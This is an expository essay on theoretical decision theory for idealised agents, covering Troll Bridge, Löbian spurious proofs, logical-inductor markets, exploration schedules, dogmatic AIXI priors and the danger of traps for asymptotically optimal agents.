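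Demski replies that a decision theory's advice should be good for any agent, including one that explores. Advice to sell the bet in every case is therefore bad, even if the exploring agent escapes the loss. This seems a fair criticism of the theory, but it does not show that an exploring agent will be exploited. The objection is especially awkward for exploration as a source of counterfactuals, because exploration supplies the positive probabilities in the way Mennen describes.

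The argument also leaves open which of the two expectations should change. In the cosmic-ray example, an agent takes the better path only when its circuits are damaged, so its conditional expectation for that path is low because of the damage. Lowering the counterfactual expectation to match would avoid the Dutch book, but the agent would still undervalue the path. Exploring far more often than cosmic rays strike would instead raise the conditional expectation, since the agent would then usually be undamaged when it took that path.

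Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* concludes that the two expectations should be equal, but that the agent doesn't have to compute one from the other. Making them converge can be hard, as in a repeated Newcomb problem where the small box contains $1 and the large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. A trader in the agent's market that reasons physically treats the contents as fixed and predicts that taking both boxes always adds $1. A trader that reasons logically predicts that taking only the large box yields $10 and taking both yields $1.

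Suppose the physical view dominates the market, and the agent takes one box to see what happens. It gets $10, as the logical trader forecast. But this market also includes bets on what the agent would have received by taking both boxes. Under the physical view, that amount is $11, and no experience contradicts it, so the logical trader probably loses the money it bet on $1. A conditional bet would have been refunded. In the five-and-ten problem, the same kind of refund protected a rich trader's false claim about the $10. Demski leaves open whether a cleverer logical trader could still make a profit here.

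He hopes to add constraints that make counterfactual expectations approach the conditional ones as the agent gains experience, but let the two differ in situations that never arise. Such an agent could suppose that its proof system shows an action to be harmful and still expect the action to turn out well. He thinks an agent needs this freedom to cross Troll Bridge.

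## Can an agent reject a good action because it believes only a fault would make it act so?

The chicken rule stops an agent from proving that it won't take an action, but the agent can still prove things about why it would take one. In the cosmic-ray example, the agent undervalued the best action because it would take that action only if its circuits were damaged. An agent that reasons by proof can similarly reject a good action because it concludes that it would take it only if its logic were faulty, even when its logic has no fault. Fallenstein found a case of this for modal UDT, which considers outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the current one.

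The agent has two actions. Action 2 always brings a middling outcome. Action 1 brings the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it brings the worst. Because PA is sound, it cannot prove this about an agent that does take action 1. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, even a program that takes it without any reasoning, but modal UDT takes action 2 and gets the middling one.

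### Worlds in which arithmetic is broken

A model of PA is a collection of objects in which all the axioms of PA are true. The ordinary numbers form the standard model. Other models contain the ordinary numbers together with extra, "nonstandard" ones that are larger than all of them. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model.

PA encodes proofs as numbers, so a nonstandard number can satisfy PA's definition of a proof even though nobody could write that proof down. In some models of PA, a nonstandard number counts as a proof of a contradiction, so the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true in those models.

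When PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets outcome u", the agent gets u in every model in which it takes action 1. If it doesn't really take action 1, the standard model is not one of these. Fallenstein observes that the agent generally takes such an action only in models where "PA proves that the agent does not take it" is true, which triggers the chicken rule. The rule guarantees that the agent takes the action in at least one model, but in that model PA has "proved" a falsehood. In Fallenstein's problem, action 1 brings the worst outcome in exactly such models.

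The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Let W be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome".

1. Suppose that PA proves W and that the agent takes action 1.
2. PA easily proves that action 2 brings the middling outcome, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. If the agent took action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 brings the best outcome or the middling one.
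3. PA has then proved two incompatible outcomes for action 1, so it also proves that the agent does not take action 1.
4. By the rules of the problem, action 1 brings the worst outcome.
5. So if PA proves W, then W is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves W.

The agent finds no proof of anything better for action 1, and takes action 2.

Fallenstein contrasts this problem with one that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. In the second problem, modal UDT can't prove what either action leads to, so it falls back on its default. The lack of proofs is at least a sign that the agent lacks information. Fallenstein's own problem gives no such sign, because PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. The argument applies only to agents that reason in PA, but one can construct a similar problem for an agent with a stronger proof system.

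### The troll under the bridge

Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a closely related problem. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that B is a real counterfactual consequence of A if PA proves that A implies B and has either no proof that A implies not-B or only a much longer one. In Eisenstat's universe, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. Eisenstat showed that PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and does not prove that it yields anything else. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

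Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits Eisenstat with all its results, presents the problem as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. A safe crossing is worth 10 and an explosion −10. The agent can instead cross through the stream, which is worth 0.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. If it finds no such proofs, it stays off the bridge. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

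1. Suppose that PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can prove that staying off yields 0, so it must have crossed because PA proves that crossing yields 10 or 0. Together with X, this gives crossing two different payoffs. PA therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. If PA proves that the agent does not cross, it also proves, spuriously, that crossing yields 10. PA can confirm that it has proved this and that the agent crosses in response. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and is inconsistent.
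5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 establish X on the assumption that PA proves it. PA can follow these steps, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, and it stays off. (Demski's original version left out step 4, which he and his readers filled in later. It also applied Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, and a commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general. Supposing first that PA proves X avoids the difficulty.)

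In this version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, not to its refusal to cross. The bridge's safety depends on the consistency of the agent's own logic, which the agent can't prove, so an agent that acts only on proof can't cross. But it should be unsure whether the bridge would explode, and instead it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

One reader noticed that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proofs. Demski answers that the troll can then treat crossing by default as another dumb reason, and the proof works again. He also thinks it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on which default action its programmer happened to choose.

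### A loss of a millionth

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to risk crossing the bridge. Demski's second agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic can refute. Under the probabilistic form of the chicken rule, it takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

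Suppose PA proves X and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and can't have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The agent is then certain of X, so it doesn't cross.

The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose that an explosion costs only 0.000001. An agent that gave the explosion a probability p would value crossing at

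10(1 − p) − 0.000001p,

which is above zero unless the agent is more than 99.99999% sure of the explosion. Demski's agent still refuses, because it doesn't weigh the gain against the risk. It is certain of the explosion on the supposition that it crosses.

The agent can have this certainty even if it gives the fault in its logic a probability of only one in a billion. If it would cross only because of the fault, that small probability cancels when the agent conditions on crossing, as it did with the cosmic rays. But unlike the agent in the cosmic-ray example, which was already disposed to take the inferior action, this agent has no reason not to cross except a proof that depends on the agent being persuaded by it.

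Some commenters expected a more realistic agent to escape the argument, because it would not know all the consequences of its axioms. Demski replies that an agent uncertain about logic still becomes certain of a proof once it sees it. One commenter objected that if "provable" in the argument means provable in PA, a limited agent might cross before it has found the proof. If it means "found by the agent's own search", the search finds only finitely many proofs, and Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply. Demski cites Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for bounded searches, but grants that it needs extra assumptions, since a limited search may not find the right proof.

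### Safe crossings don't protect the agent

Since any agent that simply crossed would be fine, one might make the agent cross at random now and then so that it could see that the bridge holds. But random exploration is also a reason to cross other than that crossing is a good idea, so in the version of the problem for exploring agents, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. Demski's chain of four rules connects random exploration directly to the chicken rule.

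Suppose PA proves that crossing on a certain round yields −10, but the agent crosses anyway. It knew that staying off was better, so it was either exploring or following the chicken rule. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge. So again, if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing yields −10.

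Demski says that an agent using a logical inductor instead of these idealised probabilities may choose to cross for a long time, get 10 each time, and apparently learn that the bridge is safe, then one day find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof for this case, which he says is more complicated. The safe crossings don't rule out this failure, because the Löbian proof need only concern later rounds. A sound theory can't prove that the agent lost 10 on a round when it gained 10, but it could still prove that the agent will lose 10 if it crosses tomorrow.

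Paul Christiano doubted the argument for logical inductors in the comments on Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. He urged great care with Löb's theorem and with what counts as a sufficiently late round. He suggested asking what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money trades to make the agent cross. Demski thought that if the market's prices jump to 100% for anything proved, a proof that crossing is harmful would bankrupt this trader at once. He accepted that a market whose prices only rise quickly might behave differently.

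An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning about itself, can also have trouble with a troll that punishes exploration. If it starts by valuing crossing at −1, it crosses only when it explores, loses 10 each time, and never learns that it could cross safely. If it starts at 3 instead, it crosses by choice, gets 10, and becomes more confident, and its occasional losses from exploring do little to change this. Its success therefore depends on its starting beliefs, while the agents that reason logically refuse to cross whatever they believed at the start.

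The learner would fail every time if the troll also punished any crossing not backed by a record of safe crossings, because no learner could then build up such a record. But Demski sees nothing wrong with a learner avoiding something that harms it on every attempt. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he uses two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and it must still seem that crossing would go well. A learner facing the original troll fails the first test because it would cross given some starting beliefs. With the stricter troll, it fails the second test because the troll punishes every attempt.

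He doesn't conclude that agents should reason logically. In the comments, he says learning algorithms quite plausibly handle such problems well, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that makes them fail. But a very capable learner would probably reason logically internally, and we would still want to know how that reasoning avoids the Löbian proof.

### Is the refusal reasonable?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the agent's reasoning looks sane when put in plain words. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The bridge would therefore blow up, so the agent had better not cross. This argument uses PA's inability to prove its own consistency, an instance of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), a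 later retelling of the problem, makes the same connection. Eisenstat's original proof also uses Gödel's theorem, though he notes that Löb's would work too.

Demski agrees with the summary but not that the reasoning is clearly sane. He compares it to that of a chess player who sees that putting his queen in danger would let him force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so he leaves the queen where it is. He has rejected a winning move by assuming that he would be a bad player if he made it.

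The commenter replied that such reasoning can be sensible. If a player's skill varies from day to day and his last few moves were foolish, he should avoid plans that require skill. Demski conceded that a move that looks foolish for other reasons can be evidence that the player will make more mistakes. He still objected to circular reasoning, where the player thinks a move is foolish only because he expects to make mistakes after it, and expects those mistakes only because he thinks the move is foolish.

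He admits that the agent that acts only on proof may not be making this mistake. It has an independent reason not to cross, since it never takes risks and can't prove that the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk, so its certainty that crossing would be harmful appears to rest only on circular reasoning. The probabilistic version is therefore the stronger argument against refusing to cross.

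Another commenter offered a defence of the agent. If the agent's program implies that the agent won't do something and the agent does it anyway, PA is inconsistent. In this sense the agent controls whether PA is consistent. Anyone who finds that absurd is assuming that PA is consistent, which the agent can't do. Demski doesn't find the idea absurd in itself, but he objects that the agent's only reason to expect the explosion is that it already expects it, and that thinking this way leads to poor results.

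A third reader suggests that the agent's beliefs would be right for an observer who knows its program. An observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, so it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agrees. However, a program still has no obvious way to separate what its action causes from what its action implies.

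### Is the problem unfair?

Alexander Appel argues in *Musings on Exploration* that Troll Bridge is a bad argument against exploring agents, although he opposes exploration steps for other reasons. In his version, a safe crossing is worth 1, staying off 0.5 and an explosion 0, and the troll blows up the bridge when the agent's exploration step is active. He shows that one can adapt this troll to most known methods of exploration:

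- Some agents explore at random, and the troll can punish them whenever they randomise.
- Others deliberately overestimate actions they have seldom tried. The troll can punish the steps they take because of this, and an agent that starts out undervaluing the bridge may settle on staying off.
- Others add a bonus to an action for the information it would bring. The troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing exceeds some threshold.

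Appel suggests that even a person might fail if the troll blew up the bridge whenever the person felt like trying something unusual. He thought at first that Thompson sampling might be an exception. An agent using this method draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. A commenter pointed out that this is still a kind of randomisation. Appel answered that the method has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect, but granted that a troll could punish the agent for crossing when it doesn't rank crossing highest.

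More generally, he argues that randomised trials help agents learn what causes what, and that the troll attacks this ability. We shouldn't expect an agent to do well in a world that removes something it needs in order to learn.

This is a good objection when the troll responds to exploration, because the agents do explore and the troll then blows up the bridge. It has less force against the purely logical version. PA is consistent, so in that version the troll never blows up the bridge, and every agent that crosses gets 10. Likewise, every agent that takes action 1 in Fallenstein's problem gets the best outcome. The agents that do badly in these two problems are avoiding a punishment that no agent ever receives.

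According to Demski, some defenders of proof-based decision theory call even the logical version unfair, because they think the agent is right to treat PA's consistency as depending on its action. He accepts that his case against their theory depends almost entirely on whether the agent can reasonably think this. He counts a reason as dumb if the theory's own supporters would recognise it as dumb. If the troll punished everyone who disagreed with some theory of counterfactuals, that would not be evidence against the other theories.

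### Does it refute the counterfactuals?

Eisenstat traces the error to the step where the proof assumes that the agent takes action 1, infers that its search must have succeeded, and then draws conclusions about PA. The search causes the action, so this step reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but we don't reason this way when we ask what would happen if someone acted differently. In a causal diagram, we answer that question by cutting the links between the action and its causes and following only the links to its effects. Eisenstat says that we don't yet have a good equivalent of this for logic.

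Demski makes a similar comparison with the smoking lesion, a standard example in the debate over evidential decision theory. In it, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people inclined to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking because it is a sign of the lesion, just as the agent at the bridge treats crossing as a sign of inconsistency. Both agents evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it, and seeing what follows.

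If Troll Bridge does refute these counterfactuals, it leaves a dilemma. An agent is open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem without the chicken rule, and to the proof about the troll with it. Demski regards the five-and-ten kind of failure as much more common, so he doesn't recommend dropping the rule until someone finds another way to block that failure. He thinks Troll Bridge may simply be too hard. He uses it to test theories of counterfactuals in a case simple enough to work out, and doesn't claim that such situations are likely to arise.

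### Ways across, and what they cost

A commenter who uses evidential reasoning said he would cross by thinking "I'm generally pretty reasonable" and then thinking no further. Demski answers that an ordinary evidential agent has to finish calculating its probabilities before it acts, so the commenter's approach would need a different theory that specifies when to stop. The Löbian proof is also short, so an agent that stopped early enough to avoid it might have to act before its beliefs had time to become sensible.

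The commenter then proposed that the agent restore its earlier beliefs whenever it finds such a proof. Demski also doubts that this would work. An agent that forgets everything will repeat the same reasoning, while one that keeps a record of where not to look may be able to infer what it forgot. Forgetting can also do harm. If a predictor punishes agents that discover its scheme and then fail to act on it, it will still punish an agent that forgets the scheme.

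Another way to avoid the problem is to weaken the agent's trust in proofs. According to a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "PA proves φ" with "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 0.95". One reason is that such beliefs don't combine as proofs do. PA proves ψ whenever it proves both φ and that φ implies ψ, but an agent that is 95% sure of each of those may be only 90% sure of ψ, which is below the threshold. The failure of Löb's theorem for these beliefs doesn't by itself get an agent across the bridge, because the original argument uses actual proofs and still applies to an agent that becomes certain of everything it sees proved.

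Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* works out a weakening of this kind for logical inductors. The argument about the bridge can use Löb's theorem only if the agent acts accordingly when PA proves that crossing is harmful. In the standard construction, the market ensures this. Once PA has proved a sentence, buying shares in it carries no risk, so even a poor trader may buy as many as it can specify, and can thereby overwhelm a richer trader who bets the other way.

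Appel limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at a time according to its budget. He then adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that bets on safe crossings. The enforcer starts buying when the price of a safe crossing falls below 51 cents, and will spend its whole budget to keep the price from falling below 50.5 cents. Since staying off is worth 0.5, the agent crosses as long as the enforcer can hold the price. If PA proved that crossing was harmful, the other traders could no longer force the price down immediately, and the agent would cross anyway. The step from "PA proves X" to "X" then fails, so Löb's theorem no longer gives a proof that crossing is harmful.

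The enforcer should also grow richer. Suppose 1% of crossings are exploratory. A trader who sells the enforcer a share for 51 cents loses 49 cents when the agent crosses safely and gains 51 cents when the bridge blows up, an average loss of 48 cents a share. Appel concludes that, with a large enough starting budget, the enforcer will very probably keep the agent crossing for ever, except when an exploratory crossing blows up the bridge.

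This conclusion assumes that news of explosions does not reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings. It also relies on Appel's unproved claim that a trader who keeps making losing bets against a much richer one will very probably never catch up. He is "extremely confident" of this because a gambler who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke.

The new market is technically not a logical inductor, because its prices for proved sentences approach 1 so slowly that a trader whose bets grow very fast could exploit the gap. Appel says that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds. He calls his solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right one not to need exploration steps.

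The method also needs someone to choose the enforcer. Garrabrant used a similar rich trader to keep an agent taking the $5. Appel argues that the usual proof that different logical inductors may settle on different bills is invalid, because a small trader could overwhelm the rich one as soon as PA proved that the $10 pays out. He suspects that the order in which proofs appear can steer any inductor to either bill. Limiting the bets prevents the small trader from overwhelming the rich one, so it presumably lets a harmful enforcer succeed as well as a helpful one.

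Demski's objection in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* applies to any solution that lets the agent follow logic less strictly. A trader who profits from the gap between what PA has proved and what the market believes makes the market more accurate. The gap should close by every ordinary standard for beliefs, but closing it makes the agent's decisions worse. Demski finds it unprincipled to make an exception only because of the bridge.

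His own proposal lets the agent believe every proof it sees but judge actions by their counterfactual expectations. Suppose these are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying off, and that a proof can't change them. Now suppose that PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation is still 10, so it crosses for a good reason and gets 10. The Löbian argument therefore fails. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations then differ only if PA proves that crossing yields −10, which never happens, so a bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

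A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's two expectations would differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish anyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and that evidential agents don't cross either. Nobody could cross, so refusing would not be a mistake. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* was more worried that the agent must be willing to expect a safe crossing even after proving that the crossing will be harmful. Demski accepts that his solution requires this. He argues that any agent whose expectations fully conform to such proofs will fail at the bridge, and that an agent can test its expectations against experience by crossing many similar bridges.

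The example only assumes that the two expectations agree in practice, and Demski has not found constraints that would make them agree without forcing the agent to follow every proof. The loosest version of the proposal requires only that an agent's expectation for an action match what happens when it takes that action. That version lets the agent cross but leaves it vulnerable to his Dutch book.

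One possible solution is a new kind of conditional bet. Garrabrant's traders built their conditional bets from ordinary shares, so a proof that crossing is harmful makes a bet on a safe crossing worthless. Under Demski's proposal, the market would price conditional bets separately, so the proof need not change their price if no crossing ever goes wrong. This means giving up the ratio formula for conditional probability even when the condition has nonzero probability, which he considers more radical than anything he has seen philosophers propose. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because bets that the market always refunds provide no feedback on its prices.

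## Can deliberate exploration be reconciled with maximising expected utility?

An agent gets feedback on an action it rates below the best only if it sometimes takes that action, but an expected utility maximiser always takes the action it rates highest. Epsilon-exploration therefore conflicts with maximising expected utility, because it sometimes makes the agent take a lower-rated action. The chicken rule avoids this conflict because a sound agent never has to act on it.

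The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose that in each round the agent explores with a total probability of 1%, and then tosses a fair coin to pick one of two actions. It takes the action it rates lower in 0.5% of rounds. If that action pays $5 less, exploring costs

0.005 × $5 = $0.025

a round on average, or 2.5 cents. If the lower-rated action loses $1,000,000, the average cost is $5,000 a round. The rule ignores the size of the loss, so an agent that knows an action is ruinous takes it as often as it would take a slightly smaller bill.

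### Exploring ever more rarely

A designer can reduce the expected utility lost to exploration by lowering the probability of exploring over time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a forum post that credits the idea to Garrabrant, sets two requirements. The total amount of exploration must be infinite, so that a rich trader who keeps steering the agent away from a good action eventually goes broke. The probability of exploring must also approach zero, so that the share of earnings the agent gives up approaches zero too.

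Exploring with probability 1/n in round n meets both requirements. The expected number of explorations in the first million rounds is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.4,

and the sum grows without limit, so an agent that uses independent random draws almost surely never stops exploring. With the coin toss and the $5 gap, these explorations cost about $36 in total, against $25,000 for an agent that explores at a constant 1%. If the probability falls as 1/n², the expected number of explorations over all time is only about 1.6. Exploration then almost surely ends, and a trader rich enough to survive the few bets it loses can mislead the agent for ever.

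The 1/n schedule still has a gap, because a trader may bet against the good action only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores on those days with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which sum to 1, so the trader can expect to lose only a finite amount. If the important decisions fall on those days, the agent may get all of them wrong. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) notes a similar weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a learner that explores at this rate can miss features of its environment that appear at exponentially growing intervals.

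The post's remedy is to explore enough on every sequence of days that a trader could pick out. Traders are efficient programs, so the only sequences that matter are those an efficient program can list. Give each such sequence X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On day n the agent explores with probability

Σ p(X) · Xₙ, where Xₙ is 1/k if n is the kth day in X, and 0 otherwise.

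On the kth day of any sequence, the agent therefore explores with probability at least p(X)/k. These probabilities sum to infinity, but the overall probability of exploring approaches zero.

The guarantee is about the very long run. If the days that are powers of 2 have a weight of 1%, the bound guarantees an average of at least one exploration on those days only after about 10⁴³ of them.

*A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* (2018) found a problem in the obvious proof that exploration continues forever. The proof is needed when the agent explores pseudorandomly, using its own market prices, because there is then no independent coin to guarantee exploration. In the proof, a trader sells shares in the sentence "the agent explores today". If the agent stopped exploring, the trader would never have to pay out on later shares, and its income would grow without limit, which is impossible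 when trading against a logical inductor.

But the market may take a long time to learn whether the agent explored. Until it does, the trader may owe $1 on every share it has sold. If the trader keeps selling, its possible losses are unlimited. If it waits to find out before selling again, it may sell so rarely that its total income is finite. The proof fails either way, although the post still presents the conclusion as very likely true.

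An update in the comments resolves the difficulty by assuming that feedback is prompt enough on some efficiently computable sequence of days. Suppose the news about day n always arrives by day 2n. A trader that sells only on powers of 2 then knows each result before its next sale. Under the plain 1/n schedule, its income would still be finite. With the weights, the price on the kth of these days is at least about p(X)/k. The trader's income would therefore be unlimited if exploration ended, and the proof works again.

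### Exploring because information is valuable

Lowering the exploration rate over time reduces the utility lost to exploration, but the rule still overrides the agent's judgement. Exploring is consistent with maximising expected utility if the agent itself expects to gain by it. In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel considers the true reason to explore to be the agent's belief that an action isn't an irreversible trap, and that what it learns will improve its later choices by enough to outweigh the utility lost now.

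His model is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI gives a positive prior probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it gains experience, and follows the plan with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. It has no exploration rule.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a much smaller set of environments. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round, and 1 in every round from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the second action always giving 0 and a 25% probability to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the other 25% over later starting rounds. Each round's reward has 0.9 times the weight of the previous round's, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

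If the agent never tries the second action, its plan is worth 0.5. It could instead try the second action once, in the first round, and keep to it only if it pays. This plan is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so a maximiser prefers it. In the first round alone, the experiment has an expected reward of only 0.25, half of what the safe action pays. The agent makes the sacrifice because it counts the rewards that the information may bring later.

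Agents built on logical inductors usually lack this motive. The agent on day n maximises its own day's utility Uₙ, so it would compare 0.25 with 0.5 and take the safe action. The experiment benefits later agents, whose utilities the day-n agent doesn't count, so someone has to impose exploration from outside. Appel objects that this setting also makes it impossible to study traps, because an action's lasting harm also falls on later rounds. He suggests giving logical-inductor agents a cumulative score like AIXI's.

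However, exploring for the value of information may stop too soon. Suppose the agent in the example tries the second action in round 100 and gets nothing. It can now rule out every starting round up to 100, and the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent takes the safe action from then on. If the second action starts paying in round 200, the agent misses half of the available reward in every later round and never finds out. It has made no mistake by its own lights, since the chance of a reward really was too small, on its evidence, to justify the cost of looking.

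### A belief too frightening to test

The agent in that example at least had sensible beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for almost any rule of behaviour, however poor, some prior makes AIXI follow it. They call such a prior dogmatic.

Let π be a computable policy, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The construction mixes two hypotheses:

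- an ordinary prior over all computable environments, with weight ε/2;
- a "hell" environment, with weight 1/2, which behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, and pays 0 for ever after the agent first departs from it.

While the agent follows π, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so its probability for the hell environment stays at 1/(1 + ε) whatever it observes. If it deviates, it expects at most ε/(1 + ε), since the best possible outcome under the ordinary prior is worth 1. It therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell, and keeps to a policy worth 0.02 even if another is worth nearly 1.

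This prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, which is all that the definition of AIXI requires. The construction puts the prior's own mixture of environments inside the hell environment, so that mixture must be among the environments under consideration. A later version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) removes this requirement by giving each environment a hellish counterpart with a much larger weight.

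Appel compares the dogmatic prior with the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem. In both cases, a false belief discourages the only action that would refute it. Leike and Hutter write that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't. Counting later rewards helped in the example with the unknown starting round, but it can't help here, because the agent expects to have no use for information once it is in hell. Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component can alleviate the problem, which it would do by making the agent take an action it is 99% sure will ruin it.

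Appel thinks such a prior will rarely matter in practice. Adding a special law of nature that applies only to one action makes a hypothesis more complicated, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it less weight. The hypothesis also matters only if it can't be tested without taking that action. But an agent can learn how dangerous a nuclear arsenal is, for example, from small tests in uninhabited areas, without firing the whole arsenal.

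This is reassuring about beliefs that resemble ordinary science, but it assumes that the prior measures simplicity reasonably. Simplicity is defined by the length of programs on some universal computer. Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of computer can make the hell environment simple, and they know of no agreed way to single out a natural computer.

### Actions that can't be undone

The opposite mistake is to explore an action that really does lead to hell. Appel's examples of inadvisable experiments include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. A trap is an action whose harm can never be undone, so an agent should not try it even once.

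If a trap is always available and an agent explores independently in every round, with at least a fixed positive probability of taking the trap each time, it will eventually take it with probability 1. In the example with ε = 1%, the agent has a 99.5% chance of avoiding the harmful action in each round. It is more likely than not to have taken the action by round 139, and its chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

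Exploring ever more rarely doesn't solve the problem. If the agent explores at a rate of 1/n in round n, its chance of having avoided the trap for 1,000 rounds is about 1.8%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. At a rate of 1/n², it has about a 36% chance of never taking the trap, but only because it soon stops exploring, which leaves it open to the rich trader. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges the conflict. Bankrupting the trader requires exploration rates that sum to infinity, and any schedule with an infinite sum makes the agent certain to take the trap eventually.

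No learning algorithm can avoid every trap without help. Kosoy (2019) gives a simple example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, with two possible environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 each round, and action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so any algorithm will do badly in at least one of them. Researchers who prove that learning algorithms perform well usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and not counting harm done in earlier episodes against the agent.

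A weaker guarantee, strong asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Formally, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still attainable must shrink to zero with probability 1. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this standard, because no agent could do better there. Cohen and colleagues show that even this standard is dangerous.

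Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum, which would mean nearly perfect rewards for ever. They call this the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible probability.

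The main step is to show that such an agent tries everything. For a single action, the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose the agent keeps having the opportunity to take some action in a recognisable kind of situation, but takes it only finitely often, say nine times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent takes the action a tenth time, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
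3. The agent never takes the action a tenth time, so it has the same experiences and makes the same choices in both environments.
4. In the second environment it was one step from perfect rewards infinitely often and never took the step. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there.
5. The definition requires it to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including this one. So it must take the action infinitely often.

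Cohen and colleagues extend this to plans of any length. For example, if an agent always has access to a plan with at least a 1% chance of destroying it, it will keep carrying out that plan until it is destroyed. The only alternative is that destruction becomes inaccessible. They call this incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of power before it could no longer destroy itself. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, a plain-language summary on LessWrong, describes incapacitation as unlikely and so predicts that the agent will be destroyed.

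The theorem counts against requiring asymptotic optimality more than against exploration in general. An agent has to try everything only if it must succeed in every computable environment, including one that turns into heaven on the tenth leap from a cliff. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable.

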